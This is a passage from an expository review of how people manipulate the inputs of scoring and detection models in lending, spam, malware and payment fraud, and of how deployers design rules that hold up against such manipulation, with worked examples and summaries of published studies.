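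The mortgage studies compare a model's predictions with what later happened, but reach different conclusions about how much of the error was strategic. The piggybacking study also checked its scores against later payments, but its data predate the trade in accounts, so it measures how far an input could change a score, not how much accuracy the model lost because of real buyers. The Medicare estimate comes close to measuring lost accuracy, because it compares the scores the same people would get under two payment systems, but it does not test those scores against each person's later medical costs. The Colombian and Indonesian studies measure only changed inputs. Neither their results nor the simulated gains from piggybacking can be converted into a rate at which a model loses accuracy. The mortgage data allow a rough comparison with ordinary drift. House prices explain less of the refitted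 model's error than lenders' behaviour might for loans from 2005, and more for loans from 2006.

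## Malware, spam and fraud detectors: strategic decay compared with ordinary drift

Some spammers, malware authors and fraudsters spend their working days looking for weaknesses in the models that detect them, which few mortgage borrowers do with a lender's model. If people adapting to a model degrade it faster than ordinary drift does in any field, they should do so in security.

### Random and aimed changes

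Suppose 1,000 cases have scores spread evenly from 500 to 700, and a deployer accepts those at 600 or above, which at first classifies every case correctly. Over a year, ordinary drift moves every recorded score 50 points up or down at random, while the true labels stay the same. The deployer then wrongly accepts about 125 of the 250 cases that began between 550 and 600, because their scores rose past the cut-off, and wrongly rejects about 125 of the 250 that began between 600 and 650, because their scores fell below it.

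Now suppose that only the 250 cases between 550 and 600 move, and only as far as the cut-off. The deployer wrongly accepts all of them, making as many mistakes as before, but the scores have moved 6,250 points in total instead of 50,000, or one-eighth as much. With half the movement of the random drift, all 500 bad cases could reach the cut-off.

The advantage of a deliberate change over a random one grows with the number of inputs. If a linear score depends equally on 100 inputs measured on the same scale, a change in a random direction typically moves the score a tenth as far as an equally large change in the direction that raises it fastest. With $n$ inputs, the fraction is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

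Strategic drift could also be faster for reasons that the example leaves out. Fraudsters can copy a trick that works for one of them, and they can adapt again to each retrained model. A payment company, like a lender, also rarely learns the true labels of the cases it rejects. Missing labels slow its recovery from ordinary drift too, but fraudsters can keep altering their transactions while it waits for labels.

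However, people stop manipulating their inputs when further faking would bring them no net gain. With the costs and gains of the earlier lending example, nobody fakes more than 50 points, so the deployer never makes more than 250 mistakes, however long it keeps the model. Ordinary drift has no such limit. If every score moved another 50 points at random each year, there would be about 313 mistakes after three years and 377 after ten. The number would approach 500, the same as deciding by coin toss.

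### How models age when nobody responds to them

Models also deteriorate when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues applied four common types of model to 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the closing prices of 11 shares. Weather doesn't respond to forecasts, and no patient, airline or trader had seen these models.

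The researchers chose data without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it at a randomly chosen later date. They measured ageing by the ratio

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)},$$

where $t_0$ is the date of deployment, $dT$ is the model's age in days and MSE is its mean squared error. A ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled.

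"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" found deterioration in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset it tested. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year, but a linear model stayed accurate.

A model that nobody alters keeps the same expected error as long as its cases come from the same distribution. If its error grows, something in the data must have changed, even if a plot of the outcome did not show it. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that drift in the data cannot fully explain model ageing and that ageing is a separate phenomenon. Their results are better evidence that the choice of model affects how much damage a given change does.

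In some of the hospital and airport data, the errors rose and fell over a year even though the outcomes had no visible seasonal pattern. If a model fails a few weeks after its deployer publishes the formula, the cause may therefore be seasonal.

The 91% figure is a share of models and does not measure how fast they age, and an increase in squared error cannot be compared directly with a rise in the share of malware that a detector misses. But models evidently often age without adversaries, in mortgage lending and elsewhere.

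### An experiment to separate the two kinds of drift

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test that a deployer can run on its own cases to detect *performative drift*. This is any change that the model's predictions cause in the data, including strategic drift.

For the test, the deployer temporarily replaces its model with a chequerboard pattern. It divides one input into bands, gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions regardless of merit, and swaps the predictions after a set number of cases. A lender might approve everyone with a score from 600 to 649 and refuse everyone from 650 to 699 for a month, then do the reverse. If applicants respond to its decisions, more of them should appear in whichever band it approves. A recession might also push applicants into one of the bands, but that shift would not reverse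 each time the lender swapped its decisions.

The method compares the first and last cases of each period to see how the mix has changed. A statistical test then checks whether the change depended on the chequerboard's predictions. In simulations, the method detected strong responses reliably and weak ones less often, and longer periods between swaps made detection more reliable. When there was no performative drift, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, which is high for a test with a nominal significance level of 1%.

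The method mostly worked despite ordinary drift, unless sudden changes came more often than the swaps. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that a group of cases could also drift by chance from one band to the next within a period, which would look like a response. They also tried two standard drift detectors. One often detected performative drift but could not have distinguished it from any other kind. The other, which monitors for rising error, missed it because the simulated responses did not make the model less accurate.

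The test has serious weaknesses for security uses. It failed completely on a set of credit card transactions of which only 0.172% were fraudulent. With the default setting, the method compares windows of 100 cases, most of which would contain no fraud. It also works poorly once subjects have finished responding to the deployer's usual model, because the data then stop changing. The deployer also has to make deliberate mistakes, so a security firm would have to let some malware through, and a lender would have to make loans it expects not to be repaid.

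Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known performative drift, so they added simulated responses to existing datasets. Their method detects only that a response exists. To compare the speed of the response with that of ordinary drift, a deployer would have to measure how much each had reduced accuracy.

### Spam filters

Dalvi and colleagues developed their spam game because the only remedy for a failing filter in 2004 was to keep rebuilding it by hand. Their filter accounts for the possibility that a harmless-looking message may be disguised spam. It estimates how many spam messages a spammer would have altered to produce exactly that message, and adds these to the spam that would have looked that way without any changes.

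In an invented example, half of all messages are spam, and a certain combination of words occurs naturally in 2% of legitimate messages and 0.1% of spam. An ordinary filter calculates odds of 20 to 1 that a message with this combination is legitimate. But if spammers add the combination to another 30% of spam because it is the easiest way to disguise those messages, the odds are about 15 to 1 that the message is spam.

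In their spam experiments, this approach greatly outperformed a filter trained in the usual way. The spammer in the game knows the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. The game also lasts only one round, and the spammer responds to the ordinary filter without anticipating the improved one. This design isolates adaptation, since nothing else changes, but it has no timescale and so can't be used to measure how fast adaptation happens.

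Later work on blog spam dealt with real change over time. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* describes a group of classifiers that detects when its own performance may be declining and then retrains itself without newly labelled examples. This reduced how often the deployer had to retrain. Such a system responds the same way whether spammers have changed tactics or bloggers have found new subjects, so its retraining record would not distinguish between them.

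### Malware detectors tested in time order

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists three reasons malware changes: malware writers fix bugs and add functions, new compilers and software libraries alter the resulting files, and malware writers disguise their programs to avoid detection. Only the third is a response to detectors. New *families* of malware, or groups of closely related programs, also keep appearing.

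Researchers often used to test detectors in a way that hid these changes. They mixed programs from different years and set some aside at random for testing. The training data then included close relatives of the test programs, some of them from later years. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this had flattered two published detectors, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They reported the $F_1$ score,

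$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of malicious apps the detector catches, $FP$ the number of harmless apps it flags and $FN$ the number of malicious apps it misses. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from all periods mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

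Pendlebury and colleagues included the test on earlier apps as an example of bad practice, but it also shows that a gap in time reduces accuracy without any strategic response. Both detectors did much worse on these apps than in the mixed test, even though nobody could have responded to a detector that did not exist yet. The larger loss on later apps may be partly due to evasion. It may also be due to new malware families, since a detector trained on later apps has often seen variants of the older families.

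Nobody was responding to these two detectors in the test on later apps either, because the researchers trained them in a laboratory after the apps had come out. Malware authors do respond to commercial antivirus products. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research which found that they often submit early versions of their malware to public scanning services and revise them until no product flags them. These revisions also harm a laboratory detector if it relies on similar inputs. The same change can therefore be strategic drift for one deployer and ordinary drift for another, as with two lenders who have the same applicants.

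*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, adds that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

### A million Android apps

More recent data cover a much longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The type that did best at the start had these results:

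| Test apps | $F_1$ | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector eventually missed nearly two-thirds of malware without raising more false alarms. Evasion would produce this pattern because it changes only malicious apps, but so could new malware that makes no attempt to hide. A detector trained on malware from 2013 and 2014 flags apps that share that malware's traits and lets through apps that don't, whether or not they are harmless.

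The decline was also uneven, with the $F_1$ score falling sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering in 2019–2022 and falling again between 2023 and 2024. If malware authors had steadily learned to evade a fixed detector, the score should not have recovered. Sampling may explain some of the drops, because Haque and colleagues found relatively little malware for 2017 and 2024, and scarcity alone lowers the $F_1$ score. A detector that misses half of all malware and flags 2% of harmless apps scores 0.66 if half of the apps are malicious, but only 0.53 if 5% are. The share of malware missed is a safer measure because it does not depend on how common malware is.

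Only ten families appeared in nearly every year. The inputs of most of them stayed fairly stable, while those of a few changed abruptly, mainly around 2017 and 2018. Much of the decline therefore probably came from new families. This would count against strategic drift if every new family had a new author, but antivirus companies name the families, and they may classify a program as a new family when an existing author has thoroughly rewritten it.

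The labels also hide some evasion. Both Android studies counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Malware that evaded every product was therefore counted as harmless, so the most successful adaptation does not appear in the results.

The rate of decline also depends on which apps researchers collect. Haque and colleagues trained the same type of detector on 2012 apps from an older dataset. Its $F_1$ score fell from 0.86 on apps from 2013 to 0.67 on apps from 2014, but then averaged 0.68 on apps from 2015–2018.

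### Known families and new ones

The Android results combine two changes, later samples of known malware families and new families, which *FARM* (2026) tests separately. Its classifier named the right family for 81.4% of the later samples, although it flagged about a third of them as unusual. Changes within families therefore had a limited effect on accuracy in this test. In an older study of Windows malware, *A Comprehensive Study on Learning-Based PE Malware Family Classification Methods* (2021), scores for naming the family fell much further on later samples from industry, by about 27% to 70%, and no method scored above 0.45.

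Both studies measure how well a classifier distinguishes one malware family from another. A program can change enough to look like a different family and still be obviously malicious. A sample of a known family may also have changed only because its author added a function, not to disguise it.

Yearly figures are too coarse to show how soon malware authors respond to a new detector. *LFreeDA* (2025) updates its detector every month and tests it on the following month's Windows malware, which is closer to the pace at which malware authors can revise a program. However, it treats all the change as natural drift and does not try to identify responses to a particular product.

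### Fraudsters who count their costs

Payment fraud provides better evidence, because a company's own staff attributed a sudden loss of accuracy to people who had studied its detector. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, a paper by Tan, Zhao and colleagues for a security conference in February 2026, analysed payments between businesses at a large, unnamed online payment company. On a typical day, customers complained about 200 to 300 of some 110,000 transactions, and the researchers treated these as fraud.

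They trained an ordinary model on transactions from 7 October to 26 November 2022, using 302 inputs such as the amount and the age of the account, and tested it on the following two months. It worked fairly well for the first 34 days. After 1 January 2023, attacks on the company became much worse, its loss rate doubled that month, and the model's $F_1$ score fell sharply. The risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the company's detector and falsified their transactions to exploit them.

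An increase in fraud alone would not explain the fall, because it would have raised the model's $F_1$ score if the model had kept catching the same share of fraud and flagging the same share of honest transactions. But the study has no control group, such as a similar company that the fraudsters left alone. Business payments may change at New Year for other reasons, and the attackers may have been newcomers rather than earlier fraudsters who had changed their methods. The attackers were also responding to the detector the company was using at the time, while the score that fell was that of a model the researchers trained on the company's data.

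Tan and colleagues also trained a model that relied less on inputs that are easy to falsify, and after 1 January it held up much better than the ordinary one. This makes adaptation more plausible, because a seasonal change in business would not be especially likely to affect the inputs that are easiest to fake. However, this model also used fewer inputs at a time, which might have helped it against any kind of drift.

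### The cost model and its results

To build the more resistant model, Tan and colleagues estimated what it costs to falsify each input. For example, a six-month-old account sells for about $42, roughly twice the price of a new one. If a detector uses an input $i$ with probability $p_i$, a fraudster who falsifies it always pays the cost $C_i$ but gains $\Delta U_i$ only when the detector uses the input. Falsifying is profitable if $p_i\,\Delta U_i > C_i$, so the detector should use the input with probability

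$$p_i = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{C_i}{\Delta U_i}\right).$$

If an input costs 40 to falsify and a false value earns 100 when the model uses it, the model would use that input 40% of the time, so falsifying it would bring no profit on average.

The company's experts sorted the inputs into three groups, with costs of 81, 72.25 and 42.25 on a scale where getting a fraud past the detector is worth 100. Dividing by 100 would give probabilities of about 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42, but Tan and colleagues used the square roots of these ratios, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65. This fits an assumption in the study's simulations that the gain from falsifying one input is $\sqrt{100\,C_i}$. The costs are expert guesses, but in simulations, errors of up to 300% in them lowered the $F_1$ score by only 6.5% on average.

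The full system runs the resistant model alongside an ordinary one. If the two disagree strongly, the system treats the transaction as falsified and follows the resistant model, unless the ordinary model has already flagged it. Over the two test months, this raised the $F_1$ score from 0.55 to 0.68 with one type of model and from 0.53 to 0.67 with another, a gain of about 24%. The 67.5% gain in the paper's abstract comes from a day-by-day comparison, and days when the ordinary model did very badly may have inflated that average.

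In the simulations, the damage also grew with the fraudsters' budget. On a public set of credit card transactions, an ordinary neural network had an $F_1$ score of 0.87 against attackers with a budget of 100, 0.55 at 300 and 0.28 at 500. In a separate comparison, a model with 11 inputs resisted manipulation better than models with 30 and 173. This result would be expected if aiming becomes more effective as the number of inputs grows, but the three models used different data.

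According to Tan and colleagues, deploying the system raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% and reduced daily attempts by 10% to 20%. They do not explain how they obtained these figures, so the attacks may partly have subsided on their own. They also report that attackers moved to other payment platforms. If so, one company's better detector changed the data that its competitors' models received.

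### Whether strategic drift was faster

The fraud study is the best evidence that strategic drift degrades a model faster than ordinary drift does. Any ordinary drift in December did little visible harm to the model, but in January it lost much of its accuracy within weeks. If the risk department was right about the cause, the January loss was due to strategic drift.

But the researchers studied this company because it had suffered an unusually severe attack, so the case provides little evidence of how often such attacks happen. A sudden failure also doesn't prove that there was an attacker, since some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested failed abruptly after working well for a long time.

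The malware results are consistent with fast adaptation but do not measure it. Detectors lost a lot of accuracy over several years, and nobody has worked out how much of the loss came from disguise rather than from new families or new software. The poor results on earlier apps suggest that a detector would lose substantial accuracy even if malware authors never learned of it.

A security firm could measure the difference more directly by training two detectors on the same day, with the same examples but different input features, releasing only one, and running both on the same new files. Ordinary drift would affect both, but perhaps not equally, so the firm would first have to check on past data that their accuracy declined at similar rates. If the released detector then began to miss more malware than the unreleased one, the gap would be an estimate of strategic drift, though probably too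 low, because some disguises would work against both.

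## Training a model to expect manipulation

A deployer that can predict how subjects will respond to a rule can choose the rule that will be most accurate after they respond. The lender that set its cut-off at 650 did this, but it knew what faking cost its applicants. A real deployer has to measure those costs, guess them, or choose a design that doesn't require knowing them.

### Fitting a linear rule to the response

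Ordinary regression picks a constant $\alpha$ and a list of weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\alpha-\beta^\top x)^2\big],$$

where $x$ is a person's *natural behaviour*, meaning her inputs when she has no reason to change them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, replace $x$ with the inputs she would choose once she faced the rule. With a linear score and quadratic costs, those are $x + C^{-1}\beta$, so the strategy-robust rule minimises

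$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\alpha-\beta^\top(x+C^{-1}\beta))^2\big].$$

The weights now appear twice because they determine both how much each input counts and how far people move it. The cost matrix $C$ can differ from person to person.

Suppose an outcome equals 1.4 times a first input plus 1 times a second, and some noise. The inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1. The first has a difficulty of 1 and the second a difficulty of 8. Half of the people never manipulate, and the other half change each input by twice its weight divided by its difficulty. With the best constant, and leaving out the noise, the expected squared error is

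$$(1.4-\beta_1)^2+(1-\beta_2)^2+\big(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2/8\big)^2.$$

The first two terms measure the information lost when the rule moves away from the natural weights. The third measures the confusion caused by some people inflating their scores while others do not.

| Rule | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.40 | 1.00 | 4.35 |
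| LASSO, moderate penalty | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| LASSO, heavy penalty | 0.40 | 0 | 2.03 |
| First input excluded | 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| No inputs | 0 | 0 | 2.96 |

The strategy-robust rule cuts the weight on the predictive but easily faked input by more than half and barely changes the weight on the other. LASSO, a common variant of regression, penalizes every unit of weight so that weak inputs drop out. Here it reduces both weights by the same amount, and as the penalty rises, the other input drops out first, leaving a rule that depends entirely on the easily faked one. A moderate penalty still helps, because smaller weights give people less reason to manipulate, but no penalty gets the error below about 1.15. Excluding the easily faked input doesn't solve the problem either, because it carries most of the information.

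The right correction also depends on who finds manipulation easy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a deployer that knew during training how hard manipulation was for each person. Ordinary regression gave the easily changed input a weight of 1.96 whether people with high outcomes were better or worse at manipulating. The strategy-robust rule gave it 1.88 when they were better and 0.31 when they were worse. It reduced squared error from 20.5 to 10.4 in the first case and from 80.1 to 29.5 in the second.

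### Paying people in Nairobi to reveal their costs

Björkegren and colleagues ran their field experiment in Kenya, where lenders score many applicants on their phone use. They cite a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one such lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, they worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that imitated these lenders but paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income. They enrolled 1,557 adults with smartphones, and the app recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone.

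In the first stage, the app made each participant a random offer every week. In control weeks, her phone use did not affect her pay. In other weeks, she might earn 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call she received, up to 250 shillings, or lose money for each one. Because the offers were random, comparing these weeks with the control weeks shows how hard a behaviour is to change. Under quadratic costs, someone who earns $\beta$ for each unit of a behaviour with difficulty $c$ adds $\beta/c$ units.

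| Behaviour | Estimated difficulty | Extra units a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |

The estimates for single behaviours are rough. In a direct regression, each extra cent per text led people to send 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16.1, though the responses to all the offers together were clearly different from zero. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th, and self-reported technical skill explained little of this variation.

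In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use led it to classify them as, for example, high earners. For each such target, the researchers had trained a standard LASSO rule and a strategy-robust rule, each with at most three inputs. Some participants learned only the target and the reward. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing their behaviour.

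The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made, deducted 0.395 for each text sent and added 0.065 for each text received. The strategy-robust rule still added 0.542 cents for each call made, but deducted only 0.107 for each text sent. It replaced the amount for texts received with a deduction of 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening, a count the researchers had found somewhat harder to change.

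### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured the root mean squared difference between what the app paid each person and what it should have paid, given her true characteristics. Averaged over all the targets, which included income, intelligence, marital status and number of friends, the errors were:

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

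Disclosure increased the error of the standard rules by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. If a deployer both disclosed its rule and switched to a strategy-robust one, its error would rise from $3.78 to $4.13, an increase of 9.3% with a standard error of 4.2 points. Disclosure alone increased the error of the strategy-robust rules by slightly more, about 11%, because they had been more accurate than the standard rules when both were secret. The appendix of August 2026 gives the same four errors, so the percentages still hold. The analysis has changed since Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported a loss of 17% for standard rules and less than 8% for the combined switch.

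This experiment is close to an ideal test of whether strategic drift is faster than ordinary drift, because the researchers randomly varied who knew the rule, and ordinary drift affected both groups alike. The standard rules had an error of $3.66 on behaviour from the control weeks and $3.78 when the researchers later used them in secret, a 3% increase that may be partly sampling error. Disclosing the rules then added 23% to the error within a week. Over a few weeks, at least, people's response to a known rule raised the error much more than everything else that changed.

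People who didn't know the formula were poor at guessing it. When it was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed.

Even when people could see the formula, they did far less damage to the standard rules than the researchers' model predicted. The error was $4.64, compared with a predicted $7.78. For the strategy-robust rules, the error was $4.13, close to the predicted $4.02. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works mainly by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, and that it may not need precise cost estimates. The overestimate also suggests that simulations in which everybody makes a perfect best response may exaggerate strategic drift considerably.

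### Reasons for caution

A check in the appendix weakens the finding about disclosure. Some participants had earlier been paid to change the same behaviours that a rule later used, which may have taught them how. Among the other participants, disclosed rules had lower errors than secret ones ($4.68 against $5.12 for standard rules, and $4.11 against $4.41 for strategy-robust rules). The figures for secret rules are noisy in this group, so they are not good evidence that disclosure helps, but they show that the 23% loss depends on which participants are included. Strategy-robust rules still had lower errors than standard rules when both were disclosed.

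That advantage may be smaller for other targets. The researchers chose targets partly because the two kinds of rule differed enough to compare, which they acknowledge favours targets whose rules are sensitive to manipulation. They also found after the experiment that their cost estimates were imperfect. Until the last week of the second stage, their rules used a wrong formula for differences in gaming ability. According to their final model, the typical rule they deployed still achieved 90% of the improvement that a corrected rule would have.

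The models also had little accuracy to protect, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. That reduces the error by less than 1.5% compared with paying everyone the average. For targets this hard to predict, a 9.3% increase in error would leave a deployer worse off than if it had collected no data. A lender with more informative inputs would have more to gain from making them robust.

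Simpler methods might work nearly as well. In simulations based on the estimated costs, a disclosed standard rule for predicting income had an error of $3.88, and the strategy-robust rule had an error of $3.59. Restricting the standard rule to behaviours that were harder than the median to change reduced its error to $3.60, almost all of the improvement. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs, but a rule trained on them still reduced the error to $3.64. None of these methods made much difference for predicting intelligence.

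A weekly payment of a few dollars is also a limited substitute for credit. Participants had nothing to repay, and most faced a given formula for only a week, whereas borrowers can spend months learning what works and telling their friends. The experiment tested only linear rules, although the 2023 version extends the method to decision trees. The researchers measured the costs in one period, before anyone had started a business helping people game the rules.

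### Simulating the response inside the computer

When scores are linear and manipulation costs are quadratic, a simple formula gives the applicant's response. A yes-or-no classifier is harder to train because an applicant either changes just enough to reach the cut-off or doesn't change at all. The number of mistakes then changes in steps as the rule changes, so the error has no useful slope for gradient descent, the usual training method, to follow.

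*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) replaces the jump with a smooth approximation. For each training example, the computer calculates which inputs the subject would choose under the current weights and measures the loss on those inputs. It then calculates how a small change in the weights would alter the loss, both directly and by changing the subject's choice, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Ordinary retraining ignores the effect on the subject's choice. Because the subjects' responses are simulated, training can run for a thousand rounds without deploying the model.

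The result depends on the cost function the deployer assumes. If the lender assumes in training that faking costs 0.02 a point, it sets a cut-off of 650. If faking actually costs 0.01, applicants can fake 100 points and the lender makes 50 bad loans. If it costs 0.04, they can fake only 25, and the lender refuses 25 people who would have repaid.

### Uncertain and changing costs

A lender that knows only that applicants can fake between 25 and 100 points can choose the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes in the worst case. With a cut-off of 662, it makes at most 38 mistakes, compared with up to 50 at 650. But if applicants can actually fake 50 points, it makes 12 mistakes at 662 and none at 650. This caution is worthwhile only if the range is realistic, because a very wide range leads to a rule that is mediocre in every likely case.

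*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* considers a deployer that knows only some of the actions available to its subjects and judges each rule by its worst-case performance over the unknown actions. It proves that for any non-linear rule, there is a linear one with at least as good a worst-case guarantee. One plausible reason is that a non-linear rule is steep in some places, and an unknown action might be available in those places. The deployer can therefore limit its search to linear rules, but finding the best one is still NP-hard in general.

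How hard an input is to change can also depend on the rule itself. Companies began selling places on strangers' credit card accounts because credit scores rewarded old accounts, and this made account age much easier to fake. A strategy-robust rule may provoke the same reaction, since it moves weight to inputs that were hard to change when the deployer measured them. In the two-input example, suppose the extra reward leads someone to sell a service that lowers the difficulty of changing the second input from 8 to 1. The error of the strategy-robust rule then rises from 0.85 to 2.04. A deployer can guard against this by measuring the difficulty of changing each input again. The appendix by Björkegren and colleagues includes a method for doing so while a rule is in use, but it requires the deployer to vary the weights at random.

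### Keeping to weights that look too low

As with a single input, a deployer that uses a strategy-robust rule will want to refit it. In the two-input example, a regression on the data the rule produces would raise the weight on the first input from 0.67 to 0.92.

In their slides *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik distinguish deployers that can resist this temptation from markets where competition prevents it. A search engine or a government programme can commit to a rule. Competing lenders will each use whatever predicts best on the applicants they see, because a lender that ignores useful information loses good customers to one that uses it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government policy or collusion could make such a market more accurate.

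Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) offers another solution, in which an agency combines the inputs into a score and lenders see only the score. Lenders can rescale the whole score, but they cannot restore the weight on one input. If the agency used the strategy-robust weights of 0.67 and 0.88, lenders would predict better by multiplying every score by about 1.2, and people would then manipulate more. The agency therefore needs a score that lenders have no reason to rescale. In this example, the best such score has weights of 0.73 and 1.04, which gives the easily faked input too little weight and the other slightly too much.

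The benefit here is small. The error is 0.90, compared with 0.92 if lenders see both inputs and keep refitting, and 0.85 if they could commit to the strategy-robust rule. The benefit disappears if lenders can obtain the inputs as well as the score, as SCHUFA's customers reportedly can on request.

### Random decisions and manual checks

Randomness can remove the reason to manipulate. Suppose the lender replaces its cut-off with a chance of approval that rises steadily from zero at a score of 570 to 100% at 630. Each extra point then raises an applicant's chance of a loan by 1.67 percentage points. Since the loan is worth 1 to her, the point is worth 0.0167, which is less than the 0.02 it costs to fake. Nobody fakes, and the lender makes about 15 mistakes among its 200 applicants.

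If every applicant were willing to fake, a cut-off of 650 would make no mistakes, while the random rule would make 15. But if only half are willing, any cut-off from 600 to 650 makes 25 mistakes, because a low one lets in fakers and a high one shuts out honest people. The random rule still makes 15, because it gives nobody a reason to fake, however many are willing. Tan and colleagues applied similar reasoning to fraud, using each input only some of the time, depending on how much it cost to falsify.

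The random rule fails if people can apply more than once. A future defaulter with a score of 590 has a one-in-three chance of approval, but after three independent applications her chance of at least one approval is 70%. The rule also fails if faking costs less than the lender assumed. At 0.01 a point, each increase in the chance of approval is worth its cost, so fakers raise their scores until their chance stops rising.

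A deployer can also abstain from deciding doubtful cases by formula and examine them some other way. The lender could approve everyone with a score of at least 650, refuse everyone below 600, and check the true circumstances of everyone in between. People who will repay then have no need to fake. Defaulters cannot afford to reach 650, and faking a score in the middle band only gets them checked. The lender makes no mistakes, however many applicants are willing to fake, but it has to check 50 of the 200.

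Abstention depends on a reliable second source of information. If the lender only spends longer on the same falsified records, defaulters will aim for the middle band. Abstention also requires enough staff to do the checks. Suppose the lender can check only 25 people, picked at random from the band, and approves the rest. 35 defaulters now gain by faking their way into the band. As they join it, each becomes less likely to be checked, and about 25 of the 35 get loans.

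### Learning from the responses themselves

A deployer doesn't need to know its subjects' costs if it can try different rules and observe the results. The lender with a cut-off of 625 kept it after refitting its model because it assumed that applicants' scores would not change. If it had tried a cut-off of 630 for a while, it would have counted 20 mistakes instead of 25, and further trials would have led it to 650, where it would have made none. It would not have needed to know that faking costs 0.02 a point, because the number of mistakes in each trial already reflects that cost.

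Dong, Roth and colleagues (2018) analysed this approach in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*. People's revealed preferences are what their choices show they value. In the model, subjects arrive one at a time, and the deployer sees only the inputs they choose to present and, afterwards, their true labels. The deployer keeps making small random changes to its weights and moves towards those that lead to lower losses. The paper proves that, for a broad family of cost functions, the deployer's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule, even though subjects would have responded differently to that rule.

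The proof needs a loss with no local minima other than the best rule, so that a series of small improvements leads there. Dong and colleagues obtained this by assuming, among other things, that only subjects with an unfavourable label manipulate, which suits spam better than lending. The deployer also has to wait for people to respond before it judges a trial, and see all its mistakes. A lender that raised its cut-off past 650 would lose good customers without finding out, since people it refuses leave no repayment record.

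The payments in Nairobi also revealed preferences, but the researchers combined that evidence with an assumption about the form of the costs. They could then predict how people would respond to rules that nobody had deployed, whereas pure trial and error requires testing on real applicants to reach each new rule.

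## Real improvement, gaming and the cost to honest subjects

With a cut-off of 650, the lender with 200 applicants makes no mistakes, but only because 50 good borrowers fake their scores. Some of them spend nearly as much on this as the loan is worth to them, and none becomes more likely to repay. A lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to object. But whether the rule is good also depends on whether people's responses do any good and on who bears the expense of making it accurate.

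### Rules that reward real effort

A teacher sees a student's marks but not how she got them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule based only on visible inputs can get people to put their effort where the deployer wants it. In their model, a subject divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and input $i$ has the value

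$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big),$$

where $x_j$ is her effort on action $j$, $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much each unit of it contributes to the input, and $f_i$ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns.

In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy her homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 to her test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to her homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Studying raises either mark more slowly, but matching an hour of it on both marks would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. If marks rise in proportion to effort, the teacher can get her to study by making the test anywhere from one-third to two-thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, she cheats, because an hour of cheating adds 2.4 to her grade and an hour of studying adds only 2.

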